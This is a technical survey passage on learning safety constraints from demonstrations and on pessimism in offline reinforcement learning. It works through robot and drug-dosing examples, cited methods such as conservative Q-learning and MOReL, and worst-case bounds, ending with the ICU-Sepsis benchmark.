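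To find high-reward trajectories that the expert avoided, the method trains a simulated agent to pursue reward under its current guess at the limits. While that guess is too loose, the agent breaks the true limit, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a real machine. A later method, ICSDICE, works from fixed data and doesn't need the simulated agent, but someone has to collect a second dataset that may contain violations.

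### Learning from safe demonstrations alone

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, simulate violations only inside a learned model. They use the safe demonstrations to train a model of how the machine moves. They then take 24-step stretches, make 64 randomly altered copies of the actions in each, and use the model to predict where the altered actions would lead. If a copy has a higher predicted reward than the demonstrator's own actions, including an estimate of later reward, they keep it as a synthetic violation.

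A short proof justifies this inference. If a stretch with higher reward than the demonstrator's stayed within the limit throughout, the demonstrator could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and collected more reward in total. That contradicts the premise that the demonstrator was doing as well as the limit allowed, so the higher-reward stretch must break the limit somewhere. The proof assumes an exact model and a perfect demonstrator, and Zhang and colleagues expect neither in practice. They checked the synthetic violations against the true limits on five simulated control tasks, and on each task at least 92% of them contained a violation.

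The second part of the method uses the demonstrations. If a demonstrator chose the best permitted action and a small change to it would have earned more reward, a constraint must have ruled out that change. This requirement is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for optimality. It helps locate the boundary between safe and unsafe, which the synthetic violations cannot do alone. A network trained only on the synthetic violations ranked states well from safe to unsafe, but it rejected every transition in a test dataset, including the safe ones. A network trained only on the optimality conditions was too permissive on four of the five tasks.

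Zhang and colleagues first tested the combined method on four mazes with hidden unsafe regions. They measured each map's overlap with the true map: the area unsafe on both divided by the area unsafe on either. The average was 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, which also had data that could include violations. Because they counted the highest-scoring 15% of each method's map as unsafe, the overlap measures how well each method located the danger more than how well it judged the danger's extent.

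For the control tasks, they used the learned limits to filter the data for training a policy, and counted the steps in an episode of 1,000 on which the policy broke the true limit:

| Simulated body | What the limit restricts | Violations with ICSDICE | Violations with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Speed of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
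| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The reductions, which range from 34.6% to 96.8%, are substantial, though the walker still broke its speed limit on 7% of steps, and results for the last three tasks varied widely between training runs. The limits came from safe data alone, but Zhang and colleagues trained the policies partly on the riskier dataset to match the earlier method's evaluation. These tests therefore don't show that safe demonstrations are enough for the whole process.

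### What several tasks add

A learner that sees only one task may forbid everything the expert didn't do. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a simulated maze with ten routes, each a separate task. A network trained on one route learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the routes. Training a separate network on each route and combining the results also failed. One network trained on all ten routes approximately recovered the true walls.

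They also give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the limit uniquely. There must be as many distinct, optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, so a grid of twelve cells with four moves in each needs 48. Each demonstrator must be giving up some reward to stay within the limit, and none may behave like a blend of the others. Even then, the demonstrations determine the costs of the actions only up to a common multiplier, because in this setting doubling every cost leaves exactly the same policies within the limit.

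Kim and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic and prove a weaker guarantee. If there are enough observed tasks and new tasks come from the same distribution, the learned policies will on average be about as safe and successful as the experts. This guarantee is useful for a kitchen robot that will keep doing the usual chores, but it offers little protection when an unusual errand takes the robot somewhere no expert had a reason to go.

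All these methods start from a known goal, and an analyst who has to learn the goal as well faces a further ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which the analyst knows the limit and tries to recover the reward. In its example, an agent that chooses partly at random is allowed to take the second of two actions at most 75% of the time. The second action has a reward 2 higher than the first, so without the limit the agent would take it 88% of the time. With the limit, the agent takes it 75% of the time for any difference in reward above about 1.1, so the analyst can infer only that the difference is at least about 1.1.

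More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when a limit restricts what the demonstrator does, more rewards can fit the demonstrator's behavior. If we know neither the goal nor the limit, the detour on the grid could come from an operator who feared X or from one who liked the top row.

### Three demonstrators who break the premises

An over-cautious operator satisfies the first four premises but not the last. Suppose X is next to a glass cabinet that the robot would clear easily, but the operator won't risk it. The algorithm marks X as unsafe, and a robot that learns from the map will take needlessly long routes. That mistake seems tolerable when it affects a robot's route, but it is more serious when it concerns a drug, because patients who would have benefited from the drug don't get it.

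An operator's ignorance can make the algorithm overestimate or underestimate danger. If the operator didn't know that the way through X and Y was open, the algorithm treats their avoidance of it as evidence of danger. Underestimates are more dangerous. An operator may unknowingly drive over a weak floor panel that happens to hold, and the integer program then records the cell as certainly safe. One uneventful crossing is weak evidence of safety. By the calculation behind the rule of three, it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a panel that gives way 95% of the time.

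The third operator has no interest in the shorter route, perhaps because the job included checking the shelves along the top row. The first premise is then false, and the detour has nothing to do with danger. Doctors who withhold a drug from people who don't need it are like this operator.

We can allow for small departures from optimal behaviour if we know how large they can be. Suppose the operator's routes are at most 50% longer than the best safe ones. The best safe route from Start to Goal then has at least 5/1.5, or about 3.3, moves, so the three-move route must still be unsafe. If the operator's routes could be twice as long as necessary, the limit falls to 2.5 moves and the three-move route could be safe. In an experiment with people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated trajectories as certainly unsafe if their cost was more than 10% below the demonstration's. They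 gave the other lower-cost trajectories a probability of being unsafe that fell to zero as their cost approached the demonstration's. The resulting map had the largest errors of any in their experiments.

Kim and colleagues added random noise to an expert's actions. They no longer recovered the true limit exactly, but their policy was as safe as the expert and performed better. An over-cautious or uninterested demonstrator is harder to learn from than a noisy one, because the errors are all in the same direction and do not average out over more demonstrations.

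Small errors about the goal can also increase violations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with one learned by a network that matched only its values, violations rose to about two to six times their previous level across the five control tasks. Violations fell on every task when the network was also trained to match the reward's slopes.

Sometimes the record shows that a premise is false. If the robot also safely crossed X on one errand and Y on another, no map would fit the original detour, so somebody must have been mistaken or had another reason. But this check only works if demonstrators differ. If every operator in the building avoids the glass cabinet, the record will look the same whether or not the cabinet is a real hazard.

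### A judged limit and a harm rate

Even when all the premises hold, the inference shows only what the demonstrator would and wouldn't accept, not how often the rejected actions would do harm, or how much. The expert's detour would look the same whether the lion ate everyone who used the bridge or one traveller in a hundred. The method of Anwar and colleagues reflects this by giving every forbidden action a penalty of 1, and they note that any other positive number would do.

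We can get a partial harm estimate by adding an assumption about how much risk the demonstrators would accept. Suppose the drug would prevent a stroke in 8% of patients with score 9, and the doctors consider its harm twice as bad as a stroke. If they simply weigh one against the other, they refuse whenever

$$\text{believed harm rate} \;>\; \frac{\text{benefit}}{\text{cost of harm}} = \frac{8\%}{2} = 4\%.$$

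Their refusals then show that they believed the harm rate at score 9 was above 4%. If they were right, the range narrows from 0–100% to 4–100%, and the earlier assumption that harm rises by at most two percentage points per unit of score narrows it further to 4–9%. At score 4, if the doctors judged the 200 untreated patients correctly on average and those patients stood to gain as much, the same reasoning would put *q* above 4%. Treating everyone would then harm at least 2.4% of them.

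As with the assumption that caution tracks danger, only the lower end of the harm estimate changes, because doctors who expected the drug to harm 5% of these patients would leave the same record as doctors who expected it to harm 90%.

A refusal is stronger evidence of harm when the patient had more to gain. If the doctors also turned away patients with a score of 9, for whom the drug would have prevented a stroke 14% of the time, they must have estimated the harm rate for those patients at above 7%. For a patient who would gain nothing, the threshold is zero and the refusal is no evidence of harm. The calculation fails if the doctors follow an absolute rule, such as never giving the drug when they can see any risk. Robots often have absolute limits, and the method of Anwar and colleagues is designed for such limits.

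All these figures depend on the doctors' beliefs. Heckman's model also uses the doctors' choices, but links them to the recorded outcomes of treated patients. There are no such outcomes at score 9, so if the doctors all learned the same mistaken warning at medical school, the estimated harm rate will reflect that mistake.

### Imitation without a cost estimate, and examples of bad behaviour

Some researchers think that inferring the costs is unnecessary. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, regard the problem as ill-posed because many cost functions fit the same demonstrations. They use two groups of demonstrators instead, one safe but possibly slow, and the other skilled but possibly reckless. Their policy imitates the skilled group as closely as it can, while taking only actions that the safe group took in the same situations:

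$$\min_\pi \; D(d_\pi\,\|\,d_P) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{supp}(d_\pi)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}(d_S).$$

Here *d* describes how often each action occurs in each state under the policy π, the skilled performers *P* or the safe demonstrators *S*. *D* measures how much two such distributions differ, and supp is the set of state–action pairs that occur at all. The safe demonstrators limit which actions the policy may take in each state, but not how often it takes them, so it doesn't have to be as slow as they are.

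The policy stayed within the cost limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks. Seo and colleagues also trained a real mobile robot, using ten fast human drives, ten careful ones and 94 unlabeled ones. It reached its goal in all ten trials without coming unsafely close to an obstacle, taking 16.9 seconds on average. A robot that imitated only the careful drives took 36.0 seconds when it succeeded.

They also prove that an ideal version of the policy has a high probability of never entering the unsafe region. But their definition of that region includes everything in the data that falls outside what the safe group did, whether or not it would cause harm. The trained policy can also stray outside the permitted actions, because it gives every action some probability. The approach works only where the two groups overlap. At score 9 it would never prescribe the drug, however harmless the drug might be there.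 (Pessimistic learners often reach a similar result by raising the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions.)

If somebody has recorded undesirable behaviour, a learner can use it directly. *OSIL* combines a small set of bad trajectories with a large, mixed set whose safety nobody has labelled. Its cost model gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and *C* is the discounted total over a trajectory. Training adjusts the model so that a bad trajectory *N* tends to have a higher total than a mixed one *U*, using the probability

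$$P(N \text{ is worse than } U)=\frac{e^{C(N)}}{e^{C(N)}+e^{C(U)}}.$$

In a navigation task, performance declined gradually as the number of bad examples fell from 50 to 5. With these examples, the learner doesn't have to guess why someone made a detour, and they can cover behaviour that no careful demonstrator would show. However, the formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so the model learns which trajectories are worse, not how often they end in harm. Running a red light at an empty junction can serve as a bad example even though nobody was hurt. To estimate a harm rate from such examples, we would need to know how many ended in a crash and whether the drivers had first checked that the road was clear.

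## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value will often pick one whose value it has overestimated. In data from cautious demonstrators, the worst overestimates are likely to be for actions they rarely or never took. Pessimism lowers the estimates for such actions before the learner chooses. This protects well against missing data, but in its usual form it does not correct for hidden selection.

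### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions, one with an average reward of 1 and the other with an average reward of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The record contains the better action many times and the worse action once. A learner that compares the observed averages picks the worse action whenever its single reward is higher than the better action's average, which happens about 16% of the time. More records of the better action don't help, because the error comes from having only one record of the worse action.

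The problem grows with the number of actions. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) considers the case in which every action is worth 0. If there are 100 actions, each tried once, and the noise in the rewards is standard normal, the highest observed reward will be about 2.5 on average. Each estimate is unbiased by itself, but the learner uses the same data to estimate the values and to choose between the actions, so it tends to choose one whose observed reward was high by chance.

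In a sequence of decisions, an action's value includes the rewards the learner can get afterwards. The standard method estimates this value by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best next action. If that next action never appears in the data, its estimated value is an extrapolation from the fitted model, and an overestimate also raises the estimated value of every action leading up to it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects such errors by trying the action and observing the result, which an offline learner can't do.

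Importance weighting avoids the guess, but a learner can exploit it in another way. Suppose the hospital's record is detailed enough to tell patients apart, and a policy may also prescribe a second drug that nobody has ever taken. A policy could then give the second drug to patients who look like the 16 who were harmed, and the first drug to everyone else. It would not treat any of those 16 as the hospital did, so each recorded harm gets a weight of zero. The estimated harm rate falls from 2% to 0%, although nobody knows what the second drug does.

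Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022) identified this flaw in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*. In their example, half the situations offer a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the others. In the other half, every action loses either 1 or 5. The best possible policy averages 0, but a policy that chooses unrecorded actions wherever the recorded ones went badly can have an estimated value of 1, because the bad situations drop out of the weighted average. In some of those situations, it may lose 5 where the recorded action lost only 1. Importance weighting is unbiased for a policy fixed in advance, but here the learner selects a policy for its high estimate. Testing the selected policy on held-out data often doesn't expose the problem, since the bad situations can drop out there too.

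Their remedy is to allow an action only if the data contain it in the same or a similar situation. They tested this on a simulator of brain tumours under chemotherapy, where random dosing scores 0 and the best policy trained by trial and error scores 100. The restricted learner scored 96, and its estimate on held-out data was off by about one point. A similar learner without the restriction scored 77, and its estimate was about 16 points too high.

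They also applied the method to the records of 14,971 patients with sepsis. On the 2,995 patients held back for testing, the new policy had an estimated score of 92, against 81 for the doctors. This is weaker evidence, because nobody used the policy to treat a patient and the estimate assumes that the doctors used no unrecorded information. Weighting the test patients by how well their treatment matched the policy also reduced the effective sample size to about 437.

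Long sequences make importance weighting even harder. If the demonstrators chose between two actions at each step by tossing a coin, only about one trajectory in a million would match a fixed plan of 20 decisions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon. This is the main reason researchers estimate the values of individual steps instead, which again requires guessing about unseen actions.

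### Subtracting a penalty

A learner that can experiment often adds a bonus to uncertain actions, so that it tries them and finds out. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes, pessimism reverses the sign. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and write $r(s,a)$ for the reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The estimated value of the action is then

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')-b(s,a),\;0\Big\}.$$

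Here $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the share of recorded uses of action $a$ in situation $s$ that led to situation $s'$, and $\hat V(s')$ is the highest estimated value of any action in $s'$. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner starts with every value at zero, applies the formula to all situations repeatedly until the values settle, and picks the action with the highest value in each situation.

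The penalty $b(s,a)$ covers the error that chance could have caused. If the record contains the action *n* times in that situation, the simplest penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

so a hundred times as many records make it a tenth as large. When *n* is zero, the penalty is as large as the highest possible value, and the action's estimated value becomes zero. In the example of the lucky result, one standard choice of penalty is about 3.2 for the action tried once and 0.1 for an action tried a thousand times. The worse action would now need a single result above 4 to win, which has a probability of about 2 in 100,000.

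The penalties also lower the estimated values of earlier actions. Suppose a common first dose always leaves patients in a condition that appears nowhere else in the data, with no record of what any doctor did next. Every action in that condition has an estimated value of zero, so the first dose's estimated value includes only its immediate reward. The learner therefore avoids both unfamiliar actions and familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar situations.

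A penalty based only on *n* can be needlessly large. For 16 harms among 800 patients, a standard version would add 4.8 percentage points to the harm rate of 2%. But a rare harm varies little from patient to patient, and the 95% confidence interval, which accounts for this low variance, extends only 1.2 points above 2%. Chen and colleagues use a penalty based on the variance.

### What the guarantee promises

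Jin and colleagues proved that a learner of this kind loses little compared with the best policy if the data cover what the best policy does. The argument is short for a single decision. Let $r_*$ be the true value of the best action, $\hat r_*$ its estimate and $b_*$ its penalty, and use the subscript *c* for the action the learner chose. If every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, then

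$$r_* \;\le\; (\hat r_*-b_*)+2b_* \;\le\; (\hat r_c-b_c)+2b_* \;\le\; r_c+2b_*.$$

The first step holds because an action's true value is at most its estimate plus its penalty. The second holds because the learner chose the action with the highest penalised estimate. The third holds because a penalised estimate is never above the true value. The chosen action is therefore worse than the best action by at most twice the best action's penalty, and this bound does not depend on the penalties for the other actions.

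For a sequence of *H* decisions, the penalties add up along the path of the better policy:

$$V^{\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;2\,E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} b(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, *V* is a policy's true value, and $E_\pi$ is an average over the situations the comparison policy π would reach and the actions it would take. Jin and colleagues state the result for the best policy, but the same proof works for any comparison policy, such as the doctors' own. If the comparison policy makes ten decisions and incurs a penalty of 0.02 at each, the learned policy's total reward is at most 0.4 lower than the comparison policy's.

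Earlier theory usually required data on every action a learner might consider, but this result requires data only on the actions of one good policy, which careful demonstrators may well supply. If the best policy would take an action they never took, the penalty for that action is at its maximum and the guarantee gives no useful bound. Jin and colleagues also showed that no other method can do much better in the worst case for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

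The guarantee also requires what Jin and colleagues call compliance, which means that what happens after an action must depend only on the recorded situation and the action. The demonstrators may choose actions in any way, even adversarially, as long as there is no hidden selection. Jin and colleagues call this assumption minimal, and it is much weaker than requiring data on everything.

### The drug record under pessimism

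The record has no treated patients at score 9, so the learner gives the drug the largest possible penalty and withholds it, whether or not the drug is dangerous.

At score 4, the record contains 800 treated patients, so the learner's penalty for uncertainty is small. With this penalty, taken from the confidence interval, the pessimistic harm rate is 3.2%, and a hospital willing to accept 5% would let the learner treat everyone. With a hundred times as many patients in the same proportions, the pessimistic rate would fall to 2.1%. The true rate with everyone treated could still be 21.6%. The penalty accounts for the number of treated patients but not for why the other 200 went untreated.

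The penalty also depends on which features the record includes. In the earlier version of the example, doctors treated 40 visibly frail patients and harmed 8. If the record has a column for frailty, the learner estimates a harm rate of 20% among frail patients, with an upper limit of about 35% because there are so few, and withholds the drug from them. Without that column, it would prescribe them the drug.

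Results from the tumour simulator also suggest that incomplete records can hurt a pessimistic learner. Liu and colleagues also tested one that assumes the recorded situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. It scored 20 out of 100 when that assumption was false, and almost exactly 100 after they added features that made it true and changed how the simulator gave rewards.

### Conservative Q-learning and the absorbing state

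Counts are of little use when situations have many dimensions, because hardly any situation occurs twice. Two methods from 2020 apply pessimism without counts.

Conservative Q-learning, the method of Kumar and colleagues, changes the objective with which a neural network learns the values. The network still tries to match the usual target, *T*, which is the reward plus the value of what follows. But it also pays for giving high values to the actions that the new policy favours, and gets credit for giving high values to the actions in the data:

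$$\min_Q\;\alpha\big(E_{a\sim\pi}[Q]-E_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q]\big)+\tfrac12 E_{\text{data}}\big[(Q-T)^2\big].$$

The number α sets the strength of the pessimism. If the network could set each value separately, the minimum would be at

$$Q(s,a)=T(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

The fraction is the importance weight. At score 4, for a policy that treats everyone, the weight is 1.25, so the drug's value falls by 0.25α. If doctors had treated only one patient in 20, the value would fall by 19α. Actions that are common in the data but that the new policy avoids can get values that are too high. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's estimated average value is still a lower bound on its true value if α is large enough. Their theorem excludes actions absent from the data, for which the weight would be infinite.

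The α needed for the bound gets smaller as the data grow, and with unlimited data almost any positive value will do. Like the count-based penalty, an α chosen to satisfy the bound protects against sampling error but gives no lasting protection against hidden selection. Kumar and colleagues reported final rewards that were often two to five times those of earlier methods.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) builds pessimism into a simulated world. The method learns a model of how situations follow one another, then labels each combination of situation and action as known or unknown, depending on whether it can guarantee the model's accuracy there. In the simulated world, any unknown combination, such as prescribing the drug at score 9, leads to an extra state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no way out. The learner then plans in this world as if it were real.

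A policy provably performs about as well in reality as in the simulated world, or better. With unlimited data, how far the learner falls short of the best policy depends on how soon that policy would reach an unknown combination of state and action. Inside the known region, the learner can behave quite differently from the demonstrators. The method had the best results in 12 of 20 benchmark tests, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

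Both ideas are still in use, and the theory has become much more precise. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that cuts off simulated trajectories when they enter an unreliable region, and shows that this is equivalent to planning with an absorbing state. Chen and colleagues report that pessimistic value iteration with a variance-based penalty needs close to the minimum amount of data when there are finitely many situations and actions, even if it is not known in advance how closely the demonstrators' behaviour matches the best policy. It is an open question whether methods that don't use a model of the world, such as conservative Q-learning, can use data as efficiently while keeping their lower memory use.

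Less is settled about large problems, where a learner has to choose its value estimates from some family of functions, such as those a neural network can represent. Jiang and Xie explain that this family often needs to do more than contain the right answer, although that would be enough in most other areas of machine learning. Guarantees for large problems therefore come with further assumptions about the family.

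### Safe behaviour from the wrong rewards

Pessimism can influence behaviour more than the reward does. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 learners on standard datasets, many of them with the true rewards replaced by zeros or random numbers, or multiplied by −1. Some of the datasets came from simulated robots that were meant to run forwards without falling, and each episode ended at a fall or after 1,000 steps.

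The table shows the average number of steps per episode for ATAC, a method with provable pessimism, and conservative Q-learning (CQL). The hopper has one leg and the walker has two.

| Data and method | Demonstrators | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill, ATAC | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, medium skill, CQL | 457 | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
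| Walker, medium skill, ATAC | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker, medium skill, CQL | 840 | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |
| Hopper, random movements, ATAC | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |

A hopper trained with ATAC and rewarded for the opposite of the task stayed up more than twice as long as its demonstrators. Li and colleagues explain this using a grid that contains a key and some lava. The recording stopped early whenever a demonstrator touched the lava, so there are no data beyond that point. A pessimistic learner gives such points the lowest possible value and therefore prefers trajectories that continue. The learner reached the key under each of three wrong rewards, whereas a program that copied the demonstrators' actions failed.

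In general, they prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of earning as much of the given reward as it can while staying within the data over the long run. If everything within the data is safe, and some policy can stay there, the learner will be safe with high probability whatever the reward.

Two choices in the experiments complicate the results in the table. When training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from the data, since otherwise a robot could have stayed within the data by falling over. Removing the falls while keeping the true reward raised ATAC's result on the random hopper data from 79 steps to 567, so the removal accounts for much of the gain in the last row. They also chose each learner's settings, from at most four combinations, by its score on the true reward in the simulator, which a real user with a wrong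 reward could not do.

The effect also depended on the data. Episodes with a third robot, the half-cheetah, never end early, so the recordings don't show which behaviour to avoid. With wrong rewards, learners trained on this data mostly did no better than the demonstrators. Results with wrong rewards were also worse when the hopper and walker data came from many different policies, because there were then many ways to stay within the data, some of them poor. Conservative Q-learning almost completely failed on the walker with wrong rewards.

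These learners inherit the caution of whoever collected the data. That is useful if the demonstrators were right, but if they avoided something harmless, changing the reward may not be enough to make the learner do it. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about social biases in data, which they say are hard to correct by relabelling the rewards. The safety of the recorded behaviour also carries over only to a learner that can act on the same information, as with the demonstrator who could see which maze hazards were active.

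### Costs need the opposite sign

Many safety problems have two quantities, a reward to maximise and a cost to keep below a limit. A pessimistic learner has to lower its estimate of the reward and raise its estimate of the cost. For the cost, the formula becomes

$$\hat Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_c(s')+b(s,a),$$

capped at the highest possible cost. Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $\hat V_c(s')$ is the estimated cost of following the policy from the next situation on.

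Reusing the reward formula, which subtracts the penalty, to estimate harm would make unfamiliar actions look safe. For the drug, adding the penalty gives a harm rate of 3.2% at score 4 and 100% at score 9. Subtracting it gives 1.2% at score 4 and 0% at score 9, so the drug would look safest for the patients about whom there is no evidence, and a hospital with a 5% limit on harm would treat all of them.

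The absorbing state needs the same care. The 2026 method that cuts off trajectories in unreliable regions gives no reward after the cut, which is pessimistic if rewards are never negative. But suppose each remaining step gives a reward of −1 and ten steps remain. Stopping then returns 0 and continuing returns −10, so the learner would head for the unknown region in order to stop. MOReL avoids this by giving HALT a penalty as bad as anything that could happen elsewhere.

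Another approach is to remove every step with a recorded cost and run an ordinary pessimistic learner on what remains. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with hazards. One pessimistic learner, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on 9 of them, and another did so on 6. The best specialised safety methods for each task, which were given the full data and the cost limit, stayed within it on 7. One of these methods, constraints-penalised Q-learning, is pessimistic about both reward and cost. It was the best specialised method on one of the harder navigation tasks, but its cost there was still 31% over the limit.

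Simple filtering compared well with methods designed for the purpose, though neither approach was reliable. On the four tasks that involved moving in circles, learners trained on filtered data had costs between 2.4 and 6.0 times the limit. Filtering also requires a record of which steps were costly. Perfectly careful demonstrators leave no costly steps to remove, so the learner depends entirely on staying within the data.

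### Acting on the worst plausible model

A Bayesian form of pessimism replaces the count with a set of models of how the world works, each with a prior weight. As data arrive, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability of the data under that model, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. To choose a policy, it sets aside the least plausible models and takes the policy whose worst result under the remaining models is best.

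Suppose a hospital considers three models of harm at score 9. All three fit the results at scores 4 and 6 equally well, so those results don't change the weight the hospital gives each model.

| Model | Weight | Harm rate at score 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rises steadily | 90% | 4.5% |
| Harm jumps above score 7 | 8% | 40% |
| The drug is toxic above score 8 | 2% | 90% |

If the hospital adds models in order of plausibility until their weights total at least 85%, it keeps only the first and plans for a harm rate of 4.5%. With a threshold of 95%, it keeps two models and plans for a rate of 40%, and with a threshold of 99%, it keeps all three and plans for 90%.

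In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) studied an idealised agent of this kind that can hand a decision to a mentor when it is unsure. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause an event that has never happened in its history, even if its designers could not have specified the event in advance. The proof assumes, roughly, that for each event the agent should avoid causing, the set of models includes plausible ones in which things go as badly as possible once the event happens. The data can't refute those models while the event has never occurred, so a cautious enough agent keeps them.

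Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used similar reasoning in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to bound the probability that a proposed action will do harm. The true model is unknown, but if it is in the set, the ratio of its prior weight to its current weight averages at most 1. The chance that its weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior weight is therefore at most δ. If δ is 5% and the true model's prior weight is 2%, the threshold is 0.1%. An analyst can take the highest harm probability among all models above that threshold, and the bound will hold with 95% confidence. In the table, that bound is 90%.

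To use the bound, the analyst must know that the prior gave the true model at least some minimum weight. A model left off the list has zero weight, and no amount of data can change that. If nobody thought of the toxic reaction above score 8, the agent would still plan for 40% even at its most pessimistic setting. But the analyst can't just keep adding models that predict severe harm, because every patient is unprecedented in some respect, and an agent that takes all of these possibilities seriously will never prescribe anything.

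Unlike a penalty based on counts, this approach can deal with hidden selection, provided that the prior includes it. At score 4, doctors in one model might choose without regard to danger, so that *q*, the harm rate the drug would have among the 200 untreated patients, is 2%. In another, they might avoid treating frail patients, so that *q* is 30%. Treating everyone would harm 2% of patients under the first model and 7.6% under the second. Both models assign the same probability to everything in the record, so their relative weights never change, even after a million patients. A hospital that gives the second model a weight of 10% and keeps models with 95% of the total weight will always plan for a harm rate of 7.6%. A hospital that gives the second model only 3% would discard it at the start and treat everyone.

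## Pessimism and worst-case bounds compared

Pessimistic learning and worst-case bounds agree about actions the demonstrators never took, but can differ widely about actions they took selectively. At score 9, where the demonstrators never acted, both methods give a harm rate of 100%. At score 4, where they acted selectively, the pessimistic learner gives 3.2%, while the worst-case upper bound is 21.6%.

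### The same answer for unsupported actions

Suppose 98% of a hospital's patients have score 6 and 2% have score 9, and a new policy gives the drug to all of them. Take the trial's 3% as exact, and write *t* for the unknown harm rate at score 9. The policy's harm rate is

$$0.98\times 0.03+0.02\,t = 0.0294+0.02\,t,$$

which runs from 2.94% to 4.94% as *t* goes from 0 to 1. A learner that gives unsupported actions the maximum penalty in effect sets *t* to 1 and gets 4.94%.

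The same is true of any policy for a single decision. Let *A* be the harm from its supported actions. For each situation *i* where it may take an unsupported action, let $w_i$ be the probability that this happens and $t_i$ the unknown harm rate. The policy's total harm rate is

$$A+\sum_i w_i\,t_i,\qquad 0\le t_i\le 1.$$

No $w_i$ is negative, so the total is largest when every $t_i$ is 1. The record contains no information about any $t_i$, so this case remains possible. A learner that assigns the worst outcome to every unsupported action therefore computes exactly the upper end of the identified set for harm. In terms of reward, that is the lower end of the identified set for the policy's value. The proof assumes no hidden selection among the supported actions and enough data to make their penalties negligible.

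*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, similarly describes pessimistic methods as manageable substitutes for the problem that bounds address when support is missing. It also warns against reporting a bound as an estimate. Reading the 4.94% as a forecast of harm would be an example of that mistake.

### Leaving the record partway through treatment

In a sequence of decisions, one unsupported action can lead to situations that appear nowhere in the data. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, prove that the result for one decision extends to this case. They assume that the only reward comes at the end of the sequence, for example when a patient dies or goes home, and that it counts the same however late it comes.

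To see why it extends, follow a policy until it first takes an unsupported action. Everything before that point depends on supported actions alone, so the record determines how often the policy gets there. Call the probability that it ever does $p_\pi$. The sequences in which it never does contribute a known amount to the policy's value. The others could end in anything from the worst outcome, worth $v_{\min}$, to the best, worth $v_{\max}$. If $J_{\text{term}}$ is the policy's value when all of them end in the worst outcome, its true value *J* satisfies

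$$J_{\text{term}}\;\le\; J\;\le\; J_{\text{term}}+p_\pi\,(v_{\max}-v_{\min}).$$

The width of the bounds on a policy's value is the chance that the policy ever takes an unsupported action, multiplied by the range of possible values. That chance grows with the number of decisions. A policy with a 1% chance of taking an unsupported action at each of 20 decisions has an 18% chance of doing so at least once, so its upper and lower bounds on patient survival are 18 percentage points apart.

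The lower end is what a pessimistic learner would calculate with MOReL's HALT state. Alif and colleagues reduce the upper end with an assumption they call no hidden benefit. Roughly, taking an unsupported action once and then following the policy is assumed to be no better than first taking a random supported action and then following the policy. The upper end then falls to the value the policy would have if each unsupported action worked like the average of the supported ones in the same situation. Like the assumption that caution tracks danger, this one changes only the upper end.

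### An intensive-care benchmark

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) is a benchmark, a standard problem for comparing learning methods. It is built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, the learner chooses one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy's value is the probability that a patient survives under it.

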